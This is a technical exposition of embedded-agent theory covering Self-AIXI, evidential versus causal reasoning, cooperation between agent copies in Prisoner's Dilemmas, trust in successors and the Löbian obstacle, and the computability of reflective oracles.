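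A robot that predicts its own actions can learn from its past behavior. Suppose a visit to the room is worth 1 if the robot follows its plan and 0 if it malfunctions, while staying outside is worth 0.5. If the robot malfunctioned on 60% of many earlier visits, it expects to follow its plan 40% of the time, so it values entering at 0.4 and stays outside. The swimmer on the island makes the same calculation, but its 40% comes only from its prior, not from experience.

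The robot still doesn't correct for every kind of interference. If something always swaps two of its actions, it keeps selecting the action it wants to happen, and the other one happens. Wyeth finds this acceptable, because a decision theory is supposed to identify the best action for an agent that has control.

### Predicting actions and observations together

Self-AIXI has separate beliefs about itself and its environment. Wyeth's agent and the embedded Bayesian agents of Meulemans and colleagues use a single mixture $\rho$ for both. Each hypothesis $\lambda$ in this mixture is a universe that predicts the agent's actions together with its observations and rewards. Wyeth's agent takes the action with the highest expected future reward under $\rho$, given the history and that action. Like Self-AIXI, it predicts its own later actions, in this case with $\rho$.

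As with Self-AIXI, a reflective oracle puts the agent's policy in the class of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues do the same for agents with finite planning horizons, using their reflective universal inductor.

The agent updates its weights twice in each step, once for its action and once for the observation and reward that follow. The update for the action $a$, and the resulting prediction, are

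$$w(\lambda\mid ha)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)},\qquad \rho(e\mid ha)=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda\mid ha)\,\lambda(e\mid ha).$$

A universe gains weight if the action was more likely under it than under the mixture. This makes the choice evidential, since the agent evaluates each action by what it would expect if it learned that it had taken that action.

Suppose a robot considers two universes equally likely. In one, the room ahead is safe, and the robot enters it with probability 0.8. In the other, the room is contaminated, and the robot enters with probability 0.2. The robot's chance of entering might be correlated with the room's safety because the engineers who trained the robot knew which kind of room it would face. Entering is worth 1 if the room is safe and 0 if it isn't, and staying outside is worth 0.6.

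Entering can't make the room safer, so causal decision theory values it at 0.5 and recommends staying outside. Self-AIXI's separate beliefs lead to the same choice. The joint mixture treats entering as evidence. It raises the weight of the safe universe to

$$0.5\cdot\frac{0.8}{0.5}=0.8,$$

so the robot values entering at 0.8 and goes in.

A robot that follows this reasoning enters in both universes, so both hypotheses are wrong about how often it enters. If the robot faces many such rooms and its class of hypotheses contains its actual policy, it learns that it always enters, and entering stops being evidence about which universe it is in. Since $\lambda(a\mid h)$ is at most 1, an action can increase a universe's weight by a factor of at most $1/\rho(a\mid h)$. An action that the agent expects with probability 0.99 can therefore increase the weight by at most about 1%.

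Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential approach partly because it allows similar agents to cooperate, which the next section discusses. They also choose it because current AI models trained on sequences of actions and observations provide the conditional probabilities it requires, but can't easily be used to calculate the effects of an intervention.

One kind of agent predicts its later actions, while another, the embedded Bayes-optimal agent, plans them. The second agent ignores its predictions about itself when it plans, but it still treats its actions as evidence about the environment. So whether an agent plans its actions doesn't determine whether it learns about the world from them.

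| Agent | Later moves | What its action is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| **AIXI** | Planned | Nothing |
| **Self-AIXI** | Predicted | Its own policy |
| **Embedded Bayes-optimal agent** | Planned | Its policy and its environment |
| **Wyeth's agent** | Predicted | Its policy and its environment |

### How much difference does the joint mixture make?

If the prior treats the agent's policy and its environment as independent, the joint mixture splits into a mixture over policies, $\zeta$, and a mixture over environments, $\xi$. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent with this prior that looks one step ahead behaves exactly like Self-AIXI. Any difference in behavior between such one-step agents and Self-AIXI therefore comes from a prior that links policy and environment.

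Such a prior can speed up learning. Suppose a policy has weight $2^{-80}$ and an environment has weight $2^{-60}$, but the universe that combines them has weight $2^{-100}$, because a short program describes both. The bound on the total expected prediction penalty is then 140 bits with separate mixtures and 100 bits with the joint mixture. These are only upper bounds, and a universe that links its parts in an unexpected way could have a worse bound under the joint mixture. But when Meulemans and colleagues average over all universes according to the prior, the joint mixture never does worse.

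Wyeth shows that with a reflective oracle, the joint mixture and the product of the two separate mixtures dominate each other, meaning that each gives any history at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it. Self-AIXI can therefore learn to predict a world in which its actions and its environment are linked, and the joint agent can learn to predict one in which they aren't. Wyeth concludes that the choice between the two agents is mostly a matter of initial bias. However, the fixed fraction may be extremely small, so the agents can still disagree strongly about an action that neither has tried.

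### Actions that the agent almost certainly won't take

To choose an action, the agent needs a forecast for every alternative, including those it is sure to reject. If $\rho(a\mid h)$ is zero, the update formula divides by zero and gives no forecast. Meulemans and colleagues rule this out by requiring a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that $\rho$ gives every possible history and action a positive probability. Including one universe in which all actions and observations are random is enough. Wyeth's mixture also meets this requirement, so the agent avoids dividing by zero even if it reads its own source code and becomes nearly certain of what it will do.

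The forecasts can still be bad. Suppose that on the island, the joint mixture gives 99% of its weight to a universe in which the agent always stays but would swim if it were in the water. The other 1% goes to a universe in which the agent jumps half the time and sinks in nine out of ten jumps. The first universe gives jumping a probability of zero, so conditioning on a jump eliminates that universe. The forecast comes entirely from the second universe, where jumping is worth 0.1, so the agent stays.

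The agent's main hypothesis about itself is correct here, since the agent does stay and would swim if it were in the water. Raising that hypothesis's weight from 99% to 99.9999% would change nothing, because the agent never uses it to evaluate a jump.

The example also shows why self-trust is not enough. Wyeth had published a theorem that an agent in a deterministic environment acts almost optimally if the mixture gives enough weight to the true environment combined with the agent's actual policy. Wyeth later marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take, and now doubts that the theorem is true as stated. Cooperative oracles might repair it. Another open problem is what happens in general as learning drives the probabilities of some actions toward zero.

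An agent's actual behavior doesn't determine what it should believe about the actions it doesn't take. Suppose an agent stays or jumps, and jumps with a small probability $\varepsilon$. After a jump, swimming is worth 1 and sinking is worth 0. If the agent sinks after nine out of ten jumps, jumping is worth 0.1, however small $\varepsilon$ is. If it swims after nine out of ten jumps, jumping is worth 0.9. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the predictions in both cases approach certainty that the agent stays.

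Meulemans and colleagues prove a broader result for settings where agents must learn what rewards they will get. For any deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make each policy a best response and that experience never contradicts. The dogmatic priors in the previous section produce such beliefs.

### Exploring, planning or ignoring the evidence

The most direct remedy is to ensure that no action is too improbable. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) modify Self-AIXI to take a random action with a small probability $\tau$ at every step. They prove that the modified agent becomes nearly optimal without the off-policy condition if its policy and the environment belong to the classes it considers.

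The proof works because the agent now takes every action some of the time. With two actions and $\tau=0.01$, each action has a probability of at least 0.005, so any sequence of three moves has a probability of at least one in eight million. If the agent's predictions about its actual future become accurate enough, they must also be accurate about what follows any such sequence. Later rewards count for less and less, so the proof only has to cover sequences up to some fixed length.

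The agent never stops making random moves, so it permanently loses some reward. Kim and Lee give figures for a related agent, AIQI, which predicts its total future reward directly and has no model of its environment. AIQI also needs a grain of truth, which a reflective oracle can supply. If each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before and the agent explores on at most one step in a thousand, their theorem guarantees a long-run shortfall of at most 0.1. Exploring less reduces the loss, but the agent then tests unfamiliar plans less often. Exploration can also be fatal, since a swimmer that makes random moves will sometimes sink. As with Thompson sampling, the guarantee does not cover opportunities that the agent has already lost.

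Wyeth obtains a similar result for the joint agent by assuming that interference gives every action a fixed minimum probability, and acknowledges that this assumption is another way of introducing exploration.

Meulemans and colleagues propose that the agent plan a few steps ahead and predict only the moves after that. On the island, planning two steps ahead is enough to make the agent jump, because it then chooses its move in the water instead of predicting it. If the planning horizon keeps growing, the agent approaches a best response to its own beliefs, even without the off-policy condition. But planning brings back the computation that Self-AIXI was meant to avoid. With two actions and one-bit observations, ten steps can unfold in about a million ways. Planning also brings back the robot's problem, since an agent that plans its moves in the contaminated room assumes it will be able to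 carry them out. And planning corrects only the agent's mistakes about its own later moves, so an agent that wrongly believes the water is full of sharks still won't jump.

A third option is to stop treating actions as evidence. Ortega, in *Universal AI as Imitation*, adopts this rule for a Solomonoff mixture over programs that generate whole histories of actions and observations. Beliefs change only in response to what the world does after an action, so a hypothesis can't lose weight merely because it made that action unlikely. If we apply this rule to the last version of the island example, the two universes keep their weights of 99% and 1% after a jump. Jumping is then worth

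$$0.99\cdot 1+0.01\cdot 0.1=0.991,$$

and an agent that maximizes expected reward jumps. For this to work, a hypothesis has to specify what would follow an action that it rules out. A program can do that, but a probability distribution over histories can't, because its conditional probabilities are undefined there. The rule also discards everything that an agent could learn from its own choices. The robot at the disaster site could no longer conclude from its past malfunctions alone that it is likely to malfunction again.

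## How does an agent reason about its copies and successors?

Suppose two identical programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma once, and each knows that the other is its copy.

| Payoffs (player 1, player 2) | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1: defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both are causal agents that choose with one query, both defect. Let $q$ be the probability that the copy cooperates. Cooperating brings $3q$ and defecting brings $5q+(1-q)=1+4q$, so defecting is better by $1+q$. After we divide the payoffs by 5 to bring them between 0 and 1, the comparison machine outputs 1, in favor of cooperating, with probability

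$$\frac12-\frac{1+q}{10}.$$

This is never more than 0.4, so a reflective oracle must answer 0. Each player defects and gets 1.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who know they are copies of each other still always defect. In the model of Fallenstein and colleagues, player 1's world program changes player 1's action but runs player 2's program unchanged. The copies' moves match, but neither player compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection when choosing.

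Two copies that use a reflective oracle don't always choose the same action. Suppose each gets a payoff of 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match, and both make the same query. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $s$, the comparison machine outputs 1 with probability $1-s$, so $s$ must be 1/2. The oracle's answers to separate calls are independent, so the copies choose differently half the time.

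### When does an evidential agent cooperate?

An evidential agent judges each move by what it would expect if it learned that it had made that move. Suppose that, whichever move it makes, it expects the copy to match it with probability $m$. Cooperating is then worth $3m$, and defecting is worth $5(1-m)+m=5-4m$. The agent cooperates if $m$ is above 5/7, or about 0.71. At $m=0.9$, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. If each player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, a match probability of 5/7 corresponds to a correlation of 3/7 between their moves.

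The agent may also be unsure whether it faces a copy at all. Say it gives probability $r$ to an opponent that always makes the same move as it does, and otherwise expects a stranger who cooperates with probability $q$ whatever the agent does. It then cooperates if

$$r>\frac{1+q}{3+q}.$$

The threshold is 1/3 if strangers always defect and 1/2 if they always cooperate, because a cooperative stranger is more tempting to exploit.

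In the repeated games that Meulemans and colleagues study, the players in every possible universe choose their moves independently, given the history. The agent's move is evidence about its copy's move only because the agent doesn't know which universe it is in. If it used a reflective oracle to look up its copy's exact probability of cooperating, its own move would give it no further evidence about the copy. Defecting would again be better by $1+q$, so the evidential agent would defect too. It can cooperate only if it chooses using its prior beliefs and the history, without looking up that probability.

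Two agents can also become convinced that they are copies as they play. Meulemans and colleagues give an example with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma whose payoffs are 2, 1, 3 and 0 instead of 3, 1, 5 and 0. With these payoffs, an agent that cares only about the current round cooperates if it gives a copy a probability above 1/2, whatever strangers do. Each agent starts with a probability $\alpha$ that the other is a copy, and otherwise expects a policy drawn independently from the same prior. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy defects in each of the first $k$ rounds if its opponent does too. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

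$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

Suppose $\alpha=0.1$, and $m_k$ falls to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 over the first three rounds. Each agent's probability that it faces a copy rises from 0.10 to 0.18, 0.36 and 0.53, so both cooperate in the fourth round. Each further match strengthens their belief, and they cooperate from then on. But some policies defect for as long as their opponent does, so $m_k$ never falls to zero. If $m_k$ never falls below 0.05, agents that start with $\alpha=0.04$ never assign a probability above 0.46 to facing a copy, and they defect forever.

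### Functional similarity

Exact copies are an extreme case. Two programs may share only some of their parts because the same developers built them, or they may have arrived separately at the same solution to a similar problem. Meulemans and colleagues call this functional similarity, and measure it by how strongly an agent's prior links its policy $\pi$ to its environment $\nu$, which includes the other agents. For a universe $\lambda$ that combines the two, the degree of similarity in bits is

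$$S=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

Here $w(\pi)$ is the total weight of all universes with that policy, and $w(\nu)$ is the total weight of all universes with that environment. In the previous section's example, the weights were $2^{-80}$ for the policy, $2^{-60}$ for the environment and $2^{-100}$ for the universe, so the degree of similarity is 40 bits. If the prior treats policy and environment as independent, the degree of similarity is zero for every policy and environment.

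The average degree of similarity measures how strongly two policies are linked, but not whether they tend to match or differ. Suppose an agent and its opponent each either always cooperate or always defect, with equal probability. If the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that they match, the average degree of similarity is about 0.53 bits. It is the same if the agent thinks the chance is 10%, but an evidential agent cooperates in the first case and defects in the second. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that a prior could link functionally dissimilar policies in this way.

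They argue that a simplicity prior favors similar agents because a universe with two copies has a shorter description. If the agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe that also contains one particular unrelated program of that length takes about 2,000 bits. A universe with two copies takes about 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to run the program twice. The prior therefore gives the universe with copies far more weight.

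A copy can still be unlikely, because there are about $2^{1000}$ unrelated programs of that length and their weights add up. If the instruction to run the same program again takes ten extra bits, the prior probability of a copy is only around one in a thousand. In the repeated game above, that is enough for the copies to cooperate only if $m_k$ eventually falls below about one in a thousand. A player that always defects also has a very short description, which may keep $m_k$ above that level. So whether the copies cooperate can depend on whether "the same program again" is simpler than "always defect", which can vary with the programming language used to define simplicity.

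Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for every such language, some policies and environments have an arbitrarily large degree of similarity under the resulting Solomonoff prior. The proof builds the policy and the environment around the same complicated subroutine, so the universe's description has to include it only once. The theorem establishes that such links exist, but not that a given agent's prior links the agent strongly enough to the opponent it meets.

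### Embedded equilibria

Two evidential agents that always cooperate are not in a Nash equilibrium, because a Nash equilibrium assumes that one player can change its strategy while the others keep theirs. Meulemans and colleagues introduce two equilibrium concepts that drop this assumption.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including what its move would reveal about the others. The player's beliefs must also give the correct probabilities for everything that actually happens. In the version with tolerance $\varepsilon$, the probability these beliefs give to any event may be off by at most $\varepsilon$.

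Mutual cooperation between copies qualifies, but we need to define what a player expects after a defection that has probability zero. We start with beliefs in which both cooperate with probability $1-\delta$ and both defect with probability $\delta$, then let $\delta$ go to zero. For every $\delta$ above zero, a player that defects expects its copy to defect too, so defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 3. These values stay the same in the limit.

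But we could also start with beliefs in which both cooperate with probability $1-\delta$ and the player alone defects with probability $\delta$. As $\delta$ goes to 0, these beliefs make the same prediction about what happens, but defecting is now worth 5. If both players always cooperate, they never observe anything that shows which beliefs are right.

An embedded equilibrium settles this by giving all players the same distribution over the universes they consider possible, which each player uses to work out what would follow a move that never occurs. If the distribution links the copies' moves, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. If the players are independent under the distribution, the usual Nash equilibria are embedded equilibria. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective equilibrium, but some subjective equilibria produce behavior that no embedded equilibrium does.

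This differs from a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator sends each player a private recommendation. The recommendations can be correlated, but a player who ignores its own doesn't expect the others to ignore theirs. So players never cooperate in a correlated equilibrium of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

The main convergence theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which all players see every move and know their own payoffs. It assumes that each player plans optimally under its mixture, which must have a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a time after which, with probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the players are in an $\varepsilon$-subjective embedded equilibrium of the remaining game. If they also share a mixture, their play comes to resemble that of an $\varepsilon$-embedded equilibrium.

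A reflective oracle provides the grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues prove that evidential agents with access to a reflective oracle approach a subjective equilibrium in any environment that a machine with the oracle can run. The equilibrium has to allow for private information because players in these environments may see different things from one another.

### The causal reply

A causal decision theorist would object that the evidential agent confuses a sign of a good outcome with a cause of one. My copy's move doesn't depend on mine. If it cooperates, I get 5 by defecting instead of 3, and if it defects, I get 1 instead of 0. Pairs of cooperators do better than pairs of defectors, but this shows only that it is good to have a cooperative copy, not that my cooperating would cause my copy to cooperate.

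Meulemans and colleagues answer that treating an action as an outside intervention makes sense only if the agent is outside the system. An agent inside the world chooses through the same processes that produce everything else there. If it ignores what its choice reveals, they argue, it loses information and its predictions can become less accurate.

The last point doesn't apply to the one-shot game with a reflective oracle, where both causal players correctly predict that the other will defect. They disagree with the evidential agent only about what would have happened if one of them had cooperated. A reflective oracle can't settle this, because it gives correct probabilities for any program we ask about but doesn't determine which program represents "what if I had cooperated?"

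A causal agent that doesn't know the rules can learn to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues describe one that considers the hypothesis that its environment copies its moves. If the agent initially gives this hypothesis probability $\alpha$, the calculation is the same as in the earlier repeated game, and two such agents start cooperating after the same number of rounds as in that game. Each then falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other's, but nothing either agent observes contradicts this belief.

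### Choosing a policy in advance

Looking up the copy's move made even the evidential agent defect. An agent could avoid this by choosing a rule before it consults the oracle, on the understanding that its copy will follow the same rule. Suppose the agent asks whether its copy cooperates with probability above 1/2. It can follow one of four simple rules:

| Rule | Expected payoff against a copy |
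|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 |
| **Always defect** | 1 |
| **Do the opposite of the prediction** | 2.25 |
| **Do the same as the prediction** | 1, 2.25 or 3, depending on the oracle |

If both players do the opposite of the prediction, they behave like the liar machine. Each cooperates half the time, independently of the other, so all four outcomes are equally likely. If both do the same as the prediction, they can both defect, both randomize or both cooperate, and the oracle's answers are correct in all three cases.

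Always cooperating is best against a copy but gets a payoff of 0 against a program that always defects. Matching the opponent's predicted move gets 1 against that program and 3 against a copy if the oracle is favorable. A cooperative oracle would select the outcome that pays 3. Wyeth suggested using a specially chosen cooperative oracle for agents that play against their copies, but had not yet studied this.

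The four rules are easy to compare because the game is small and the players are exact copies. In general, an agent would have to know which other programs would change along with its own. Under functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure occurs. Meulemans and colleagues object that this requires reasoning about what would follow if a fixed algorithm gave an output it doesn't give, and that nobody has properly defined such reasoning.

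Purely causal reasoning can also favor choosing a policy in advance. Suppose an agent builds a program to play the game for it, and the opponent uses the oracle to predict the program's move and then makes the same move. The agent gets 3 if the program cooperates and 1 if it defects. Because the choice of program affects the opponent's move, a causal agent builds one that cooperates, although it would defect if it played against its own copy.

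### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that builds a successor has to judge in advance how well the successor will choose. Suppose the agent takes an action only if a formal system $T$ proves that the action is good, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule in situations the agent can't foresee. To approve the successor, it has to prove in $T$ that whenever $T$ proves an action good, the action is good. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if $T$ proves that a statement is true whenever $T$ proves it, then $T$ proves the statement itself. The agent could therefore justify this trust only for actions it can already prove good, not for the successor's judgment in general. It could trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each generation would have to use a weaker system than the one before. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this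 problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

### Asking about a successor

An agent with a reflective oracle can ask how likely its successor is to do well, even if the successor uses the same oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove nothing about successors, so what follows only illustrates how their method could apply.

Suppose the agent can do a job itself, which is worth 0.75, or build a successor to do it. A coin will determine which of two situations the successor faces:

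| Situation | Value of action A | Value of action B |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **Tails** | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The successor sees the coin and uses one query to choose the better action. The agent writes a machine that simulates the coin and the successor, then outputs 1 with a probability equal to the value of the result. Averaged over the coin, that probability is $(0.9+0.7)/2=0.8$. The agent queries the oracle about this machine at threshold 0.75, gets the answer 1, and builds the successor. If a flaw made the successor always choose A, the probability would be 0.6, and the agent would do the job itself.

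The agent can rely on the oracle's answer because the reflective conditions apply to machines that use the same oracle. Even a successor that tries to contradict the oracle can't make the answer wrong. Suppose a successor asks whether it will act well with probability above 0.75, then acts badly if the answer is yes and well if it is no. The oracle must then randomize, as it does for the liar machine, and the successor acts well exactly 75% of the time.

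Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this because the oracle's answer is not a proof in a system that both agents use. But the agent now has to assume that its oracle is reflective, so the problem of trusting the successor's reasoning becomes a problem of trusting the oracle.

Wyeth makes a similar point about all machines that use a reflective oracle. They fit together like Lego blocks, so we can put an agent's code inside a larger program and evaluate how well it does. Several conditions have to hold, though:

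- **The oracle must be the same.** If the successor uses a different one, the agent's answers are about the wrong behavior, as happened to the two players with different oracles in the coordination game.
- **The agent must know the successor's program.** If it knows only that the program is one of several, it can query the oracle about a random choice among them, but the result is then only as good as the probabilities it gives them.
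- **The simulation must halt.** If the successor never acts, a machine that waits for its action never halts, and the oracle may give it any value. The simulated world therefore needs a clock, so that failing to act counts as doing nothing.

If successors build their own successors, small mistakes can add up. Suppose each generation estimates values by binary search and may choose an option up to 0.001 worse than the best. If each generation's results count 0.9 times as much as the previous generation's, the total loss is at most $0.001/(1-0.9)=0.01$. Without discounting, the total loss has no such limit. Comparing the options with one query, as reflective AIXI does, avoids the loss.

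The discussion so far covers only successors whose programs the agent can write down and whose results it can score. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how an agent could safely modify its own decision algorithm or goals while staying aligned with its earlier version's goals.

### Endless postponement

Without discounting, a line of successors may put off a job forever. Suppose each generation can either press a button or leave it to the next. The outcome is worth 1 if any generation ever presses the button and 0 otherwise. Each generation decides with one oracle query about a machine that compares pressing now with waiting. The machine evaluates waiting by simulating later generations until one of them presses.

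If the oracle always answers "wait", no agent presses the button, and none of these simulations ever halts. The reflective conditions allow any answer about a machine that never halts, so they allow "wait" every time. The machines query the oracle only about each other, so these answers extend to a complete reflective oracle. Every generation then follows that oracle and never presses the button.

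Other reflective oracles make the first generation press immediately. Under still others, each generation presses with probability 1/2, so some generation almost surely presses eventually. Waiting is then worth as much as pressing, so the oracle may randomize. The reflective conditions therefore allow both lines of successors that are certain to press and lines that never do.

Discounting rules out the bad case. Suppose each delay carries a 10% chance that the world ends with the button unpressed. The simulation now halts with probability one, so the oracle's answers must be correct. Pressing is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.9, so the comparison machine outputs 1 (favoring pressing) with probability at least $(1-0.9+1)/2=0.55$. The oracle must therefore answer "press", so the first generation presses.

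Successors may still have good reason to wait for a while. Suppose the prize for pressing is 1/2 in the first generation, 2/3 in the second, 3/4 in the third, 4/5 in the fourth, and so on. With the same 10% risk per delay, these prizes are worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.5832 to the first generation, and later ones are worth less. The first two generations therefore wait and the third presses. Without the risk, every generation would do better to leave the button to the next, but if they all did so, nobody would ever get the prize. No policy is optimal in that case, so an agent couldn't find one even if it predicted its successors correctly.

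## Can a reflective oracle be computed or approximated?

The existence proof gives no method for finding a reflective oracle's answers. In 2016, Leike and colleagues described a program whose successive approximations converge to a reflective oracle. The program never indicates how close its approximations are, and provably no program that converges to a reflective oracle can.

### Four levels of computability

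Wyeth and colleagues distinguish four levels, each of which includes the ones above it in this table.

| Level | What some program can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Computable** | Print the exact value | Whether a given number is prime |
| **Estimable** | Give the value to any precision we request | The square root of 2 |
| **Lower semicomputable** | Produce estimates that rise toward the value | The probability that a given coin-flipping program halts |
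| **Limit-computable** | Produce estimates that converge to the value from any direction | Whether exactly one of two given programs halts |

In the third example, we run the program on longer and longer sequences of coin flips and add up the probability of those on which it has halted. The total can only rise, but we can't tell how much further it will rise. In the fourth, we guess "no" at first, change to "yes" when one program halts, and change back to "no" if the other halts too. We change the guess at most twice, but we may never know whether another change is coming.

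Leike and Hutter compare a program of the fourth kind to an anytime algorithm, which we can stop at any point to use its current guess. No ordinary program's guesses converge to quantities beyond this level.

With a halting oracle, we could check whether a guess is good enough. If the current guess is 0.62, we write a program that continues the calculation and halts if a later guess differs from 0.62 by more than 0.01. If the oracle answers that this program never halts, the true value is within 0.01 of 0.62. Otherwise, we calculate more guesses and try again. So every limit-computable quantity is estimable with a halting oracle.

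### No reflective oracle is computable

To compute an oracle, a program would have to estimate, to any precision, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query. Suppose some program could do this. We could then write a machine $D$ that obtains its own code and estimates, to within 1/3, the probability $a$ that the oracle answers 1 to the query about $D$ at threshold 1/2. $D$ outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise.

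$D$ flips no coins and never consults the oracle, so it always outputs the same bit, and a reflective oracle must give a fixed answer about it. If $a=1$, the estimate is at least 2/3 and $D$ outputs 0, so the oracle should have answered 0. If $a=0$, the estimate is at most 1/3 and $D$ outputs 1, so the oracle should have answered 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the program can't exist.

The liar machine doesn't cause this problem because it receives only one random answer, which makes its own output random too. $D$ calculates the probability of each answer, so randomizing the answers doesn't solve the problem.

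A program that imitated the oracle by flipping coins would fail too. If it worked, another program could estimate the oracle's probabilities by going through the possible coin flips and adding up the probability of each answer, but no program can estimate them.

### Why the oracle can't decide halting

An answer of 1 about a machine doesn't show that the machine halts. Leike and colleagues also rule out settling the question with any combination of queries to the limit-computable oracle that their search produces.

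Suppose that, with this oracle, some machine $T$ outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 when its input program halts and below 1/2 when it doesn't. A query about $T$ at threshold 1/2 then always correctly determines whether the program halts. We have just seen that correct answers about halting let a machine estimate a limit-computable quantity, and this oracle's own probabilities are limit-computable. An oracle machine could therefore estimate them and do what $D$ does. All its queries would have fixed answers, so its output would also be fixed, and the same contradiction would follow.

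The proof works for every limit-computable reflective oracle. It doesn't work for the earlier oracle that stores the answers to the halting problem in its cutoffs for a looping machine, so that oracle can't be limit-computable.

### Searching for an oracle

The search begins with a numbered list of all queries. A $k$-partial oracle is a table that assigns each of the first $k$ queries a probability that its answer is 1, and each probability must be a multiple of $2^{-k}$. There are $2^k+1$ such multiples from 0 to 1, so there are $(2^k+1)^k$ possible tables.

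| $k$ | Possible values for each query | Number of tables |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3 | 3 |
| **2** | 5 | 25 |
| **3** | 9 | 729 |
| **10** | 1,025 | About $10^{30}$ |

Leike and colleagues write that there are two tables at the first level, but their definition allows three, with the values 0, 1/2 and 1. This discrepancy doesn't affect the proof.

The right probability may not appear in any of the tables. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about itself twice at threshold 1/2, outputs 0 if both answers are 1, and otherwise outputs 1. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $a$, the machine outputs 1 with probability $1-a^2$. The oracle can't always answer 1 or always answer 0, because the machine's output would make either answer wrong. It must therefore randomize, which is allowed only when $1-a^2=1/2$, so $a=1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.707. This number is irrational, so the tables can only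 approach it. The nearest values at the first five levels are 1/2, 3/4, 3/4, 11/16 and 23/32.

To test a table, the program runs each machine in the first $k$ queries for up to $k$ steps, under every possible sequence of coin flips. If a machine makes a query whose value in the table is $a$, the program gives the answer 1 probability $a-2^{-k}$ and the answer 0 probability $1-a-2^{-k}$, replacing any negative value with zero. It abandons the run with the remaining probability. It also abandons any run that takes more than $k$ steps or makes a query outside the table.

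The test therefore calculates lower bounds on each machine's output probabilities. A table fails if the bound for output 1 is above the query's threshold but the table's value isn't 1, or if the bound for output 0 is above one minus the threshold but the value isn't 0. The test takes a finite number of steps.

Suppose the table includes the liar machine's query at threshold 1/2, and the machine finishes in time. At $k=3$, the bounds for outputs 1 and 0 are $1-a-\frac18$ and $a-\frac18$. Only the values 3/8, 1/2 and 5/8 pass. At $k=10$, only 1/2 and its two neighbors pass, and each neighbor is less than 0.001 away from 1/2.

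A table at level $k+1$ extends one at level $k$ if it changes none of the old values by more than $2^{-k-1}$. It also adds a value for one more query. The program looks for an extension that passes the test, then an extension of that one, and so on. If none passes, it backtracks and tries another table at the level before. After level $k$, the changes to any value can add up to at most

$$2^{-k-1}+2^{-k-2}+\dots=2^{-k}.$$

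The 2016 proof subtracts $2^{-k-1}$ from each answer's probability, which is too little. One step requires that the lower bounds never fall as the tables get longer. A value can drop by $2^{-k-1}$ at the next level, so the amount subtracted must shrink by at least that much, but it shrinks by only $2^{-k-2}$. Wyeth and colleagues instead subtract $2^{-k}$, which shrinks by exactly $2^{-k-1}$.

Their version also finds strict oracles for machines with any finite number of outputs. For each machine, input and output, the table's values must not rise as the threshold rises, and at most one of them can be strictly between 0 and 1. Another test requires the cutoffs to add up to one. For example, if a machine has three possible outputs and a table answers 1 at threshold 0.4 for each, the cutoffs add up to at least 1.2, so the table fails.

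### Why the search settles down

The test can accept a wrong value for many levels before rejecting it. Suppose a machine counts for a million steps and then outputs 0, and a query concerns this machine at threshold 1/2. Before level one million, the test doesn't reach the machine's output, so it may accept the value 1. After that, every extension fails. The changes allowed after level $k$ add up to at most $2^{-k}$, so the value can't move from 1 to 0 in small steps. The program has to go back to the level where it first gave this query a value.

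But the program can't backtrack to the same level forever. If we round a reflective oracle's probabilities to the nearest allowed values at each level, every table passes and extends the one before, so at least one endless chain exists. A table that doesn't begin an endless chain has only finitely many descendants, because each table has finitely many extensions. The program eventually exhausts these descendants and drops the table for good. So at level 1 it eventually reaches a table that begins an endless chain, and keeps it. The same then happens at level 2 and every later level.

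The tables that it keeps converge to a reflective oracle. If a machine outputs 1 with probability above the threshold, the lower bound on that probability eventually exceeds the threshold, and from then on only the value 1 passes.

The program can never determine that a value is final, or even that it is within a given distance of the right one. If it could, the oracle would be estimable, which the machine $D$ shows is impossible. This limit applies to every method of approximating a reflective oracle.

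The search is also too slow to be practical. A computer that tested a billion tables per second would need about 40 trillion years to test every table at level 10. The program may not have to test them all, but level 10 covers only ten queries, which are far too few to describe an interesting agent.

### Consistent guessing

The proof that no reflective oracle is computable used very little of the definition, because $D$ is an ordinary program without coin flips or queries. So no program could replace the oracle, even if the program only had to be right about ordinary programs that halt.

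This easier task is the consistent guessing problem. We get a program that outputs 0, outputs 1 or loops forever. If it halts, we must give its output. If it loops, we must still answer, but either bit is allowed. A reflective oracle solves the problem with one query at threshold 1/2.

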